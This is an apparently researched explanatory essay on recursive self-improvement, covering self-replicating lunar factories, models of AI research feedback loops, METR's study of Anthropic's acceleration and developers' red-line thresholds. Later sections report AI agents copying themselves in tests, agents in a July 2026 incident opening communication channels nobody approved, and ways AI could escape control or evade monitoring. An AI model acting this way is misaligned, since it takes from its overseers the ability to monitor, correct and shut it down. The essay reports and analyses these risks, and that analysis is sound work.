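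Even if the factory can make every kind of part, it also has to make enough of each, fast enough. A workshop that can make any gear but takes a week per gear might never finish a copy that needs thousands of them.

### Why the last few per cent are hard

Freitas and Zachary name microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as typical vitamin parts. These are light but hard to make, so it makes sense to import them. A factory's frame can be a few millimetres out and still hold up a roof, but the balls in a good bearing must be round to within a fraction of a micrometre. The grinding machines that make them also need good bearings.

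Chips are harder still to make. The NASA team estimated that the equipment for making microelectronics would weigh about 7 tonnes. Chips have since become far more powerful, and the factories that make them far larger. A single machine for printing the finest patterns on today's chips weighs well over 100 tonnes, more than NASA's entire seed. A lunar factory could use older and simpler chips, but it would still need extremely pure silicon, many special chemicals and a nearly dust-free room. On Earth, this work takes a long chain of specialised companies. Whoever supplied the chips could therefore limit how many factories there were, even if the factories made everything else.

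Some ordinary-sounding materials are a problem because lunar soil contains so little of them. Freitas and Zachary measure this with an extraction ratio for each element,

R = O/(E × I),

where O is the element's share of the finished factory, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of it that the chemical plant recovers. R is then the mass of soil the factory must process for each kilogram of itself. Lecture slides by Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, titled *Self Replicating Machines 2*, give the average carbon content of lunar soil as 124 parts per million. If 1% of the factory were carbon and the plant recovered 90% of what was in the soil, R would be about 90. A 100-tonne copy would then take 9,000 tonnes of soil, or roughly two Olympic swimming pools full.

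Iron requires much less digging. If it made up a tenth of the soil and half of the factory, R would be only about 6 at the same recovery rate. A factory that extracts all its elements from the same soil has to dig enough to supply the element that is scarcest relative to its needs. Halving the carbon in the design could therefore nearly halve the digging, but halving the iron would not reduce it.

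The chemical plant also uses up substances that never become part of the factory. NASA's design dissolves minerals in hydrofluoric acid, which contains fluorine. The soil averages 68 parts per million of fluorine, according to Ellery's slides, so replacing each kilogram lost would take about 15 tonnes of soil, even if the plant extracted all the fluorine in it. The plant would have to recycle its acid almost completely or import more.

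Asteroids, comets and moons differ in what they contain and how easily a machine could mine it, so different places would require different processes. Hein and Baxter think the main challenge for the AI in a self-replicating spacecraft is adapting the design to the materials it finds. General methods, such as heating loose soil until the grains fuse, work almost anywhere but tend to give weaker products. Pure metals and good alloys need specialised equipment, which makes closure harder.

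### Later plans for the Moon

Ellery chooses parts that a lunar factory could make. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls almost 100% closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue. It also requires the factory to make the tools that make its parts. Ellery later proposed 3D-printed electric motors, and vacuum tubes in place of transistors. Vacuum tubes are made of metal, glass and ceramic, so they don't require a chip factory.

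The drawback of vacuum tubes is their limited computing power. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, had nearly 20,000 tubes and filled a large room, whereas a modern processor has billions of transistors. A factory with vacuum tubes might run simple control circuits, but it could not run a large language model. It would need either very simple behaviour or instructions from better computers elsewhere. Relying on those instructions would make the factory less self-sufficient in information, even as it became more self-sufficient in materials.

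Philip Metzger and colleagues at NASA proposed in 2012 to close the gap gradually. The first machines would be simple, people on Earth would control them, and the difficult parts would come by rocket. Each generation of machines would build a slightly better one using more local materials, until the industry could sustain itself. The team estimates that the plan needs as little as 12 tonnes landed on the Moon over about 20 years. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* states that most of the necessary technical progress would be in robotics and 3D printing. Centauri Dreams (2017), a website about interstellar flight, describes the starting machines as "almost self-replicating" and the expected result as millions of tonnes of industry within a few decades.

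Metzger's figure is much lower than NASA's 100 tonnes largely because his seed doesn't have to reproduce at first. This makes the plan easier to start, and each stage would be useful even if the next one failed. But it only postpones the hardest parts of closure. The final stages assume that machines will by then be able to make good electronics from lunar soil, which nobody has tested.

The plans differ so much partly because nobody knows how small a self-sufficient industry can be. Freitas and Zachary point out that the world economy is certainly one example, since as a whole it makes all the machines that make its machines. It also contains millions of factories and billions of people. A 100-tonne seed would have to do on a tiny scale what has so far taken the whole world economy, though it could leave out almost everything that people make for their own use.

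### Robots that make robots

The use of robots to make robots long predates the recent interest in humanoids. In the mid-1970s, a Japanese government study set out goals for an "unmanned" factory in which ten people would do the work of about 750. The factory's intended abilities included self-reproduction. In 1980, the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant where robots would make other robots with hardly any human intervention. It expected about 100 supervisory staff to produce $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in the first year, and 200 people to produce $300 million worth after five years.

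Freitas and Zachary expected such plants to start a feedback loop. Robots would make robots more cheaply, lower prices would increase demand, and higher demand would pay for more automation. Fanuc did open its plant, and its robots have helped make robots ever since. Industrial robots have become much more common, but after more than four decades there has been no runaway growth. Final assembly and machining account for only part of a robot's cost. People still design the robots, order the materials and decide how many to make, and other companies supply the chips.

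Makers of humanoid robots now have similar plans. In March 2025 the American company Figure announced a factory that could build up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and said its own humanoids would help build them. A humanoid can move between jobs that a fixed arm can't reach, so it might replace some of the people who still feed parts into machines or connect cables. That would increase robots' share of the assembly work but add little to material closure, because the motors and chips would still come from outside the factory.

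As of October 2026, no company has shown a factory in which robots turn raw materials into complete robots. The warehouse arm could probably help assemble another arm today if engineers gave it the parts, a fixture and a program. To make the parts, it would also need a foundry, a machine shop, a motor plant, a chip factory and something to run them all.

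## How fast could the progression go?

Software could improve very fast if AI systems did all the research on it, with each doubling of efficiency arriving sooner than the last. Chips, factories and robots would take longer, because each round of building lasts months or years. Researchers disagree about whether the software feedback loop can sustain itself. Calculations published in September 2026 put it below the threshold needed to do so, but they use poor data, and METR's November study of Anthropic suggests that the loop has strengthened.

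### A model in which AI does all the research

The simplest model assumes that AI does all the research, that the amount of research it does is proportional to its software capability, and that the hardware never changes. Capability here means efficiency, so doubling it lets the same chips do twice as much research per day.

The outcome depends on the returns to research, or r, which is how many times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 1.3, software doubles each time cumulative research grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.3), or about 1.7. Each doubling therefore takes about 1.7 times as much research as the one before. But the AI systems are now twice as productive, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

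2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1),

which is about 0.85. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much research as the last, and the factor is about 1.35. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
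| 1.3 | 0.85 times as long | 6 weeks | 2 years and 8 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient in every case. When r is 1.3, however, the doubling times shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them add up to a finite period:

6 ÷ (1 − 0.852) ≈ 41 months.

The model therefore predicts unlimited capability after about three and a half years. In continuous form, capability A grows as dA/dt = kAᵖ, where k is a constant and p = 2 − 1/r. The curve reaches infinity at a definite date exactly when p, and therefore r, is greater than 1. If r is less than 1, software keeps improving but ever more slowly, unless people add hardware. *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes a passage that calls this outcome a "software fizzle".

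### Where the model breaks down

No real system can become infinitely efficient, so some assumption must fail before month 41. In the example, the 34th doubling would take less than a day, and by then the software would be more than eight billion times as efficient as at the start, on the same chips. According to the quoted passage, the returns to research should worsen well before that point, and the explosion would fizzle out.

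The model also leaves out the time it takes to put an improvement to use. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that capability can reach infinity only if this time shrinks towards zero fast enough. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The faster computers let them double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If every round takes at least a week, only finitely many fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability stays finite too.

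If each doubling in the earlier example needs a new training run of at least two months, growth follows the original curve for about 27 months. After that, efficiency doubles every two months, which would still be faster than any past progress in computing. At month 41, when the simple model predicted infinite efficiency, the software is about 16,000 times as efficient as at the start.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts a similar sequence. AI shortens the generation time, so growth speeds up. When the time can't shrink any further, growth settles into a steady but much faster exponential, then eventually levels off as improvements run out. A finite speedup would still carry risks. If AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year, and safety research and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond.

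Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. As a system's accuracy on a set of tasks approaches 100%, the average time between its mistakes approaches infinity. The same could happen to METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of task measured, but the system might still be poor at other things.

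We can't tell from past data which curve AI progress is following. Epoch AI compared curves on measures of AI capability and found that several kinds of accelerating curve predicted the held-back results well, so it could not determine a growth rate. Curves can look alike over two or three years and still differ enormously over ten.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues did this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), using figures from earlier studies. Better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year, while the main research inputs, staff and computation for experiments, also grew about threefold. The two rates are roughly equal, so r is about 1, which is the threshold.

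This estimate is very uncertain. Other studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite put the yearly gain in efficiency from 1.5-fold, for pre-training at small scale, to tenfold, for the whole process of making a model. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. Each doubling in the simple model would then take about three times as long as the last with the low value of r, and about 30% less time with the high value.

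The growth of research effort is just as hard to measure, because companies do not publish how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and research agents. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that agents were still a small share. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the same progress implies a lower r.

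Companies in industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to maintain a steady rate of progress, which suggests caution about how fast AI could improve. But unlike better seeds, which don't produce more plant breeders, better AI software can supply more research labour on the same chips. The simple model depends on this difference, so AI progress could accelerate if r is above 1, even though ideas become harder to find.

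### Could a shortage of computation block the loop?

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and only about 10% into final training runs. If the number of chips stays fixed, a laboratory with a hundred times as many AI researchers might have to divide the same experiments among them.

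How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research labour grows 100-fold while computation for experiments stays the same. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, research output does not grow. If output instead follows the square root of the product of labour and computation, a standard compromise in economics, it grows tenfold.

Even the compromise can prevent an explosion, because research effort would grow only with the square root of software capability. Each doubling would then take 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. At an r of 1.3, that is about 20% longer, whereas in the earlier calculation each doubling took 15% less time. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

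Better software can also relieve the shortage. If a new training method halves the computation a model needs, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. AI researchers might also choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. If the number of useful experiments grew in proportion to software efficiency, the threshold would return to 1.

That remedy works only if small experiments predict what happens in large models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose results Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that much algorithmic progress has been greater at large scales. An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper gives an extreme example, with capability C, algorithms A and training computation T:

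C = min(A, T) × T.

In this example, better algorithms help until A equals T. After that, capability stays at T² until someone supplies more computation. AI could then invent excellent algorithms that nobody had the chips to use. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

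Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour and computation can replace each other in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly assign extra researchers or AI labour to some teams and extra computation to others. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. The shortage of computation is a plausible reason to expect slower growth, but without such data nobody can say how much slower.

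### Is the present loop strong enough?

People still do much of the research, so whether progress can sustain itself today depends on how much each new model helps them. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1.

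They set the first at 1 and the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. On these figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Since r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research. For it to come as quickly as the last, those 4.5 points have to double research productivity, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's whole research effort about 15% more productive.

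The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, or roughly 60% of what the loop would need. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If so, the loop was even weaker.

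The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In September 2026, he calculated on the economics blog Noahpinion that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Much of the gap between his figure and that of Cunningham and colleagues could come from different estimates of how much AI has raised research productivity. In their formula, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, whereas Anthropic's staff reported four times.

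Naam also argues that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI does research. OpenAI's models completed only 86% of its internal research tasks without help, even when the tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80% on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks that would take a person three hours. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is too large for that difference alone to explain.

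This evidence counts more against full automation than against acceleration, because Cunningham and colleagues' condition does not require AI to work alone. Noah Smith, who runs the blog, is undecided about Naam's case, but he says the dispute may matter little in practice because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most areas either way.

The more serious problem with both calculations is that the strength of the loop changes. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the return has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent return would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

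Even a loop that crossed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of model-making than others, which could produce a temporary growth spurt. If two necessary processes each take half of the computation and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency would only double even if that process came to need no computation at all. *Lossy self-improvement* argues more broadly that friction grows as companies add agents and computation, because more work is lost or repeated, and predicts that progress will look closer to a straight line in retrospect.

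### How delays limit the speed

A loop can be strong enough to sustain itself and still be slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Burtsev, treats improvements rather like infections in an epidemic. Its reproduction number is

R = χa/σ,

where a is the boost that better AI could give to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing and integration, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If R is greater than 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If R is less than 1, the effect fades. For example, if a unit of progress could raise research productivity by 20%, three quarters of that survived, and progress became 10% harder, R would be 1.5.

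In this model, extra staff or chips speed up research without changing R, because they also use up the easy improvements faster. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that a loop sustains itself. A laboratory with an R of 0.5 could progress quickly by spending heavily. Another could have an R of 1.1 and show no acceleration for years.

However much research a laboratory does, it has to wait for each improvement to be built into a working successor. If this delay is τ, the extra progress from an early gain can grow at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ. With an R of 1.5, that progress takes at least 1.7 times the delay to double. A six-month delay therefore gives a doubling time of at least ten months, even with unlimited staff.

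Self-amplification can also end while plenty of progress remains possible. In Burtsev's main example, σ is 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the distance to the current approach's limits that has been covered. If the boost from AI stays the same, an R of 1.5 at the start falls to 1 when x is one third and to 0.75 when x is one half. A scientific breakthrough could move the limits and start another period of amplification.

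Sharing between laboratories, by contrast, raises R. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they could, with an R of 1.1. Estimates for a single company, such as Cunningham and colleagues' comparison for Anthropic, could therefore miss a feedback loop across the industry.

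### What METR's November study changes

After the calculations by Naam and by Cunningham and colleagues, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This finding makes a weak loop less plausible, particularly since METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express also reports that METR thinks AI's contribution grew over time, as it would if the loop were strengthening.

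Algorithmic progress may have accelerated more than the doubled pace of the index suggests. Before the acceleration, according to *From AGI to ASI*, training computation across the field grew about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, for a combined 12-fold yearly gain. If the index rises by a fixed number of points for each 12-fold gain, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, doubling its pace takes two such gains a year, or 144-fold. If training computation still grew fourfold, algorithms and training methods had to supply the remaining factor of 36, which is more than three successive threefold gains. The part of progress that AI can influence most directly may therefore have sped up more than threefold. This estimate is very rough, partly because better training on checkable tasks can raise the index more than it helps research.

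Even so, the study does not show that r is above 1. Research effort has also grown quickly, especially the work done by agents. If effort also grew 36-fold, r would be 1.

The productivity gain that staff reported in polls doubled within a few months, but METR considers the polls weak evidence. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a doubling of research productivity passes the threshold if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points higher than the older one.

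Some forecasts already look too cautious. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters for the probability that the growth rate of effective computation, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. By October 2026, the upper end of METR's range for the speedup at Anthropic had reached threefold.

According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, computation or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because, as Mowshowitz points out, the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could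 be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

### From software to chips and factories

If software improvements run out or stall for lack of chips, AI might still speed up progress by improving the hardware. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves algorithms and data (the software loop), designs better chips (the chip-technology loop), and builds more chips (the chip-production loop). A software explosion needs only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion needs the first two, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three. Forethought stresses that one of the wider explosions could happen even if the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion by itself.

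*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts the delay in a round of improvement at seconds for an agent's harness, months for pre-training, and decades for a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips. The table applies Burtsev's limit to delays of different lengths, with R held at 1.5.

| Kind of improvement | Example of a delay | Shortest doubling time for the extra progress |
|---|---|---|
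| Changes to a model's harness or later training | 4 weeks | 7 weeks |
| A new model trained from the beginning | 6 months | 10 months |
| A new chip design, installed in data centres | 2 years | 3.4 years |
| A new way of manufacturing chips | 10 years | 17 years |

The fastest improvement loops also tend to reach their limits soonest. An agent can rewrite its harness many times in a day, but it still runs on the same model. A new generation of chips takes years to arrive, but it then makes every experiment cheaper. Progress could therefore come in bursts, with software improving rapidly after each new generation of chips and then slowing until the next.

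The loops connect through money before they connect through robots, because better AI earns more revenue, which the company can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so a software loop at 60% of the threshold could still meet it if the economic loops supplied the other 40%. They expect the economic loops to be slower. Politics can slow them further. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

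The world's stock of AI computing power has recently doubled about every seven months. That rate is a poor guide to how fast an automated industry could copy itself, because chipmakers draw materials, workers and money from a much larger economy. As the AI industry grows, it has less of an outside economy to draw on, and its growth depends more on how quickly its own factories can build another set of factories.

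*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with existing physical technology, if AI did all the thinking and robots did all the manual work. It also suggests that tiny machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. This second estimate is based on comparisons with living things and on how industries have improved with experience, so it is little help in predicting the next decade. The one-year figure matches the replication time NASA's team chose for its lunar factory, but nobody has measured either. Reaching the one-year rate or the faster one would also require nearly complete material closure.

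Construction time makes a large difference even when a factory is very productive. Let P be the number of years an industry needs to produce equipment equal to its own, and τ the number of years before new equipment starts work. If the industry reinvests everything, its growth rate g satisfies

g = (1/P) × e^(−gτ).

If P is one year and new factories start producing immediately, the industry doubles about every 8 months. If new factories take two years to build and start up, the doubling time rises to about 20 months. Making every factory twice as productive would then shorten it only to 14 months.

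At 20 months per doubling, a thousandfold expansion would take almost 17 years. That would transform the world economy, but people would see new mines, factories and power plants appear over many years. A software loop with a delay of a few weeks could go through dozens of rounds before builders finished the first new factory.

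## Do the steps have to come in this order, and where does the danger begin?

The four steps can come in almost any order. AI programs have already exchanged knowledge and, in tests, copied themselves, although people still make all their hardware. The danger can also begin before the last step, because a system that has only learned to break into computers can do serious harm.

### Does each step need the one before?

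A machine that reproduces needs instructions for building itself, but it doesn't have to discover them. A single bacterium in a dish of nutrients can become a colony of millions overnight, though it has no brain and, at the start, no other bacteria to communicate with. It inherits its instructions in DNA that evolved over billions of years. NASA's lunar factory would likewise have followed a design that engineers had worked out in advance.

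Machines can also extend their hardware without learning. Many websites use a simple program that rents another server whenever traffic passes a set limit, and the program keeps following the same rule however many servers it adds. Machines don't have to extend their hardware before they communicate, either. The 1,200 agents in the July 2026 incident exchanged messages on computers that people had built, and the Qwen agents in Palisade's tests copied themselves without designing any chips.

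Living things took the steps in roughly the reverse order. Evolution can only improve things that already reproduce, so reproduction had to come first. Learning came later, and tools that extend the body came later still. Engineers can build machines one at a time, so they can start with learning and leave reproduction until last. Copying a program is far easier than making chips, so an AI system may well spread to many computers before it can build one.

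Some steps still depend on others. A factory that lands among unfamiliar minerals has to adapt its design, so either the factory or the people who direct it must learn. If the factory consists of many specialised machines, they must communicate. Reproduction from raw materials also requires making parts, which the second step does not require, because a robot can extend itself with parts that somebody else made.

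### The bootstrap fallacy

A machine could also get stuck at the first step if there is a limit to how far it can improve its own learning. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examined the view that a machine can't improve itself indefinitely. Supporters of this view called the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy", because every program designed to keep improving itself had eventually stopped improving. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest to succeeding, but both stalled after a promising start.

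Hall asked whether there is a level of ability, which he called universality, above which a learner can improve without limit. He considered two further arguments against such a level. The first is that chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they try. The second is that every learner relies on built-in assumptions about what it will find. Strong assumptions make learning faster but narrower, so a learner fast enough to be useful may always be limited.

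Hall countered that failed attempts don't prove something is impossible, because living cells reproduce themselves even though no factory can. Evolution searches for improvements and builds on them, much as Lenat's programs did, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life.

Hall found the argument from science most convincing. Individual scientists forget things, become set in their ways and die, but the scientific community can replace its mistaken assumptions and has no known limit to what it can learn. If people can build a machine as capable as a scientist, they can build a community of such machines. Hall concluded that universality is possible, and that unlimited improvement would need many AIs at the level of research scientists, which would make a takeoff slower than some people feared.

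The absence of a known limit doesn't prove that there is none. Science has also had a growing number of researchers and steadily improving instruments, so its record doesn't show what a fixed number of machines could do. Hall's argument also depends on a community whose members have different biases, and a thousand copies of one model might share the same blind spots. If he is right, communication between varied learners comes before unlimited improvement, whereas the four-step account puts all learning first.

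Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but this prediction now looks wrong. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, report that several leading laboratories say AI now writes most of their new code. But they find that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, so nobody has yet built the community of machine scientists that Hall thought necessary.

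### Making hardware or buying it

In 2009 Hall argued in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* that an AI trying to improve its own hardware would do better to specialise and trade. An AI that is best at software should sell software and buy chips, while one that is best at designing chips should sell designs and buy software.

Hall supported this with rough numbers. He assumed that about 30,000 researchers together improve AI as fast as chips improve under Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, so each researcher adds about 0.002% a year. A lone human-level AI working on itself would do no better, so Hall argued that it should work as an accountant and spend its salary on new computers. Even if it gradually got better at making chips, Intel would too, so buying would remain the better choice.

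This argument makes the second step optional, because a machine that can pay for hardware never has to make any. It also fairly describes AI companies today, which rely on outside factories even when they design their own chips. But the argument assumes that the AI starts alone. A company that runs hundreds of thousands of agents might do as much research as the rest of its field, and then buying other people's improvements would offer less advantage.

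Hall also imagined 30,000 AIs taking over all the research and renting servers with the researchers' former salaries. If chips and software both improved at the pace of Moore's Law, the group would grow to the equivalent of 5 billion people in ten years, or about 3.3-fold a year. Hall called this an upper bound, but *From AGI to ASI* estimates that cheaper computation and better algorithms together brought a 4.5-fold gain each year even before AI did much of the research. His upper bound has therefore held up less well than his case for trade.

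### When would people stop being needed?

If machines can buy what they don't make, no single machine needs to be able to reproduce itself. The economy as a whole already makes the machines that make its machines, but people do some of the work at almost every stage. Production would stop without them, even where they do only a little of the work, just as the lunar factory would stop without its vitamin parts. The important change comes when machines can do the remaining work too.

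Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes how this could happen through ordinary business decisions. Software could take over investment and management as well as labour, until there were "robot companies with robot workers owned by robot capitalists". A mine might automate its trucks, a bank its lending and a chip factory its inspections. Each change could save money, and nobody would have to decide that the economy should run without people.

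People can stop being needed without losing control. A retired shareholder does no work for a company but can still vote to replace its managers. But while a factory needs technicians, they can stop it by walking out. Once it can run without them, people have to rely on laws, ownership and the ability to switch machines off. Sienicki and Sienicki count a permanent loss of meaningful influence over the future as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive and prosper. They add that handing work to machines does not amount to this as long as people have a realistic way to take back control.

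An AI that had gained control might still have reasons to leave people with something. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that, under "surprisingly weak conditions", even an acquisitive superintelligence would not take everything. He draws partly on the idea that a ruler who takes a share of all production gains when the subjects produce more. But this incentive weakens once machines can do people's work for less than it costs to feed them. The incentive also protects people's property better than their authority, since a ruler can treat taxpayers well without giving them a vote.

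### What could go wrong at each step?

| Step | What could go wrong | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The system acquires a dangerous skill or pursues a goal nobody intended | The developer, by withdrawing the system or restoring an earlier version |
| Extending hardware | More computing power lets a faulty system do more, and do it faster | Cloud providers, chipmakers, electricity companies and investors |
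| Communicating | A mistake or a harmful plan spreads to every connected system | The operator of the network, if it notices |
| Copying a program | Copies keep running after the developer shuts down the original | Many computer owners and internet providers acting together |
| Reproducing from local materials | Factories multiply without suppliers that people could cut off | Anyone who can reach the factories or cut their power, while there are still few of them |

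Human control weakens unevenly from one step to the next. Building new hardware takes years and requires many companies to cooperate, so many people have a chance to object. But copying a program can take minutes and may need nobody's permission. A system that skips the hardware step could therefore escape control sooner than one that takes the steps in order.

The first step can already cause harm inside a laboratory. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who took over such an agent could subtly influence the company's next AI systems without needing self-replication or a robot. The company could restore an earlier version, but only if it noticed the change before the change spread to later models.

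The way systems communicate can make such problems harder to notice. Researchers monitor some systems by reading the reasoning they write in English. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that systems would be much harder to supervise if they mainly communicated in machine-optimised code or languages of their own. An operator could require agents to use English, but the message board in the July incident shows that agents can set up channels nobody approved.

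Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system could cause catastrophe without malice, because it might acquire resources or avoid interruption simply to complete its task. A system without superhuman ability in every field could also cause great harm if enough institutions relied on it for important decisions.

A serious accident would lead to extinction only if the harm spread, people failed to stop it, and the survivors could not recover. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each of these conditions needs its own evidence. As an invented example, suppose there are five safeguards and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000, but if they all rely on the same faulty monitoring system, it could be close to one in ten.

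The possible damage also depends on what kind of AI the process produces. Conitzer describes three levels. At the first, AI becomes much better at things like hacking and proving theorems but stays mostly within computers. At the second, it acts directly in the physical world, for example by controlling robot factories. At the third, it understands the world in ways people can't follow, so we couldn't give it useful advice.

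These levels differ from the four steps. The first level needs neither new hardware nor robots, and the third could in principle arrive without them. At the October workshop, Conitzer's group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Their ideas ranged from fixing security holes to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so widely because the participants had different outcomes in mind.

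### Thresholds and red lines

Developers mark dangerous progress mainly by its speed. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safeguards to the risks of its models, includes a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause, rather than more computation or other inputs.

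Anthropic said in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a 9 November document on the new Mythos 5.2 model says Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress.

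The declaration may have come late. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic, concluded on 6 November that the company had already crossed the line. METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it, almost four months before the declaration. At double speed, four months bring as much progress as eight used to. Anthropic has admitted that it did not always recognise faster progress immediately and might miss it again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

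80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by the time Anthropic reached the threshold, it planned to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. If Anthropic is late to declare that it has reached the threshold, progress could therefore already be fast while the safeguards are incomplete.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework warned in 2023 that a self-improving model could produce gains faster than people could anticipate and react to. The April 2025 version made self-improvement a tracked category with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, for example by sustaining five times the 2024 pace for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic,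 about twice the earlier pace, would be well short of that.

Scientists from China and the West set a different limit at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, whether the result is an exact copy or a new system of similar or greater ability. On a literal reading, some open-weight models have already exceeded this limit by copying themselves in tests without human help, although researchers had told them to. Because the limit applies to what a system can do, a government would have to test for the ability before anything had gone wrong.

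Governments can't enforce any of these lines without information. Sarma and colleagues find that laboratories do not systematically report how much research they have automated, how much computation they devote to AI-run experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. The researchers recommend policies that would work well across a range of possible futures. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* adds that recent transparency laws don't focus on this kind of progress, so outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies volunteer. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly.

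### Does it pay to start first?

A company that wants to wait may fear that a rival will go ahead anyway. Conitzer models this as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. A player who starts a process of recursive self-improvement gains 1, but each process causes expected damage of r to both players.

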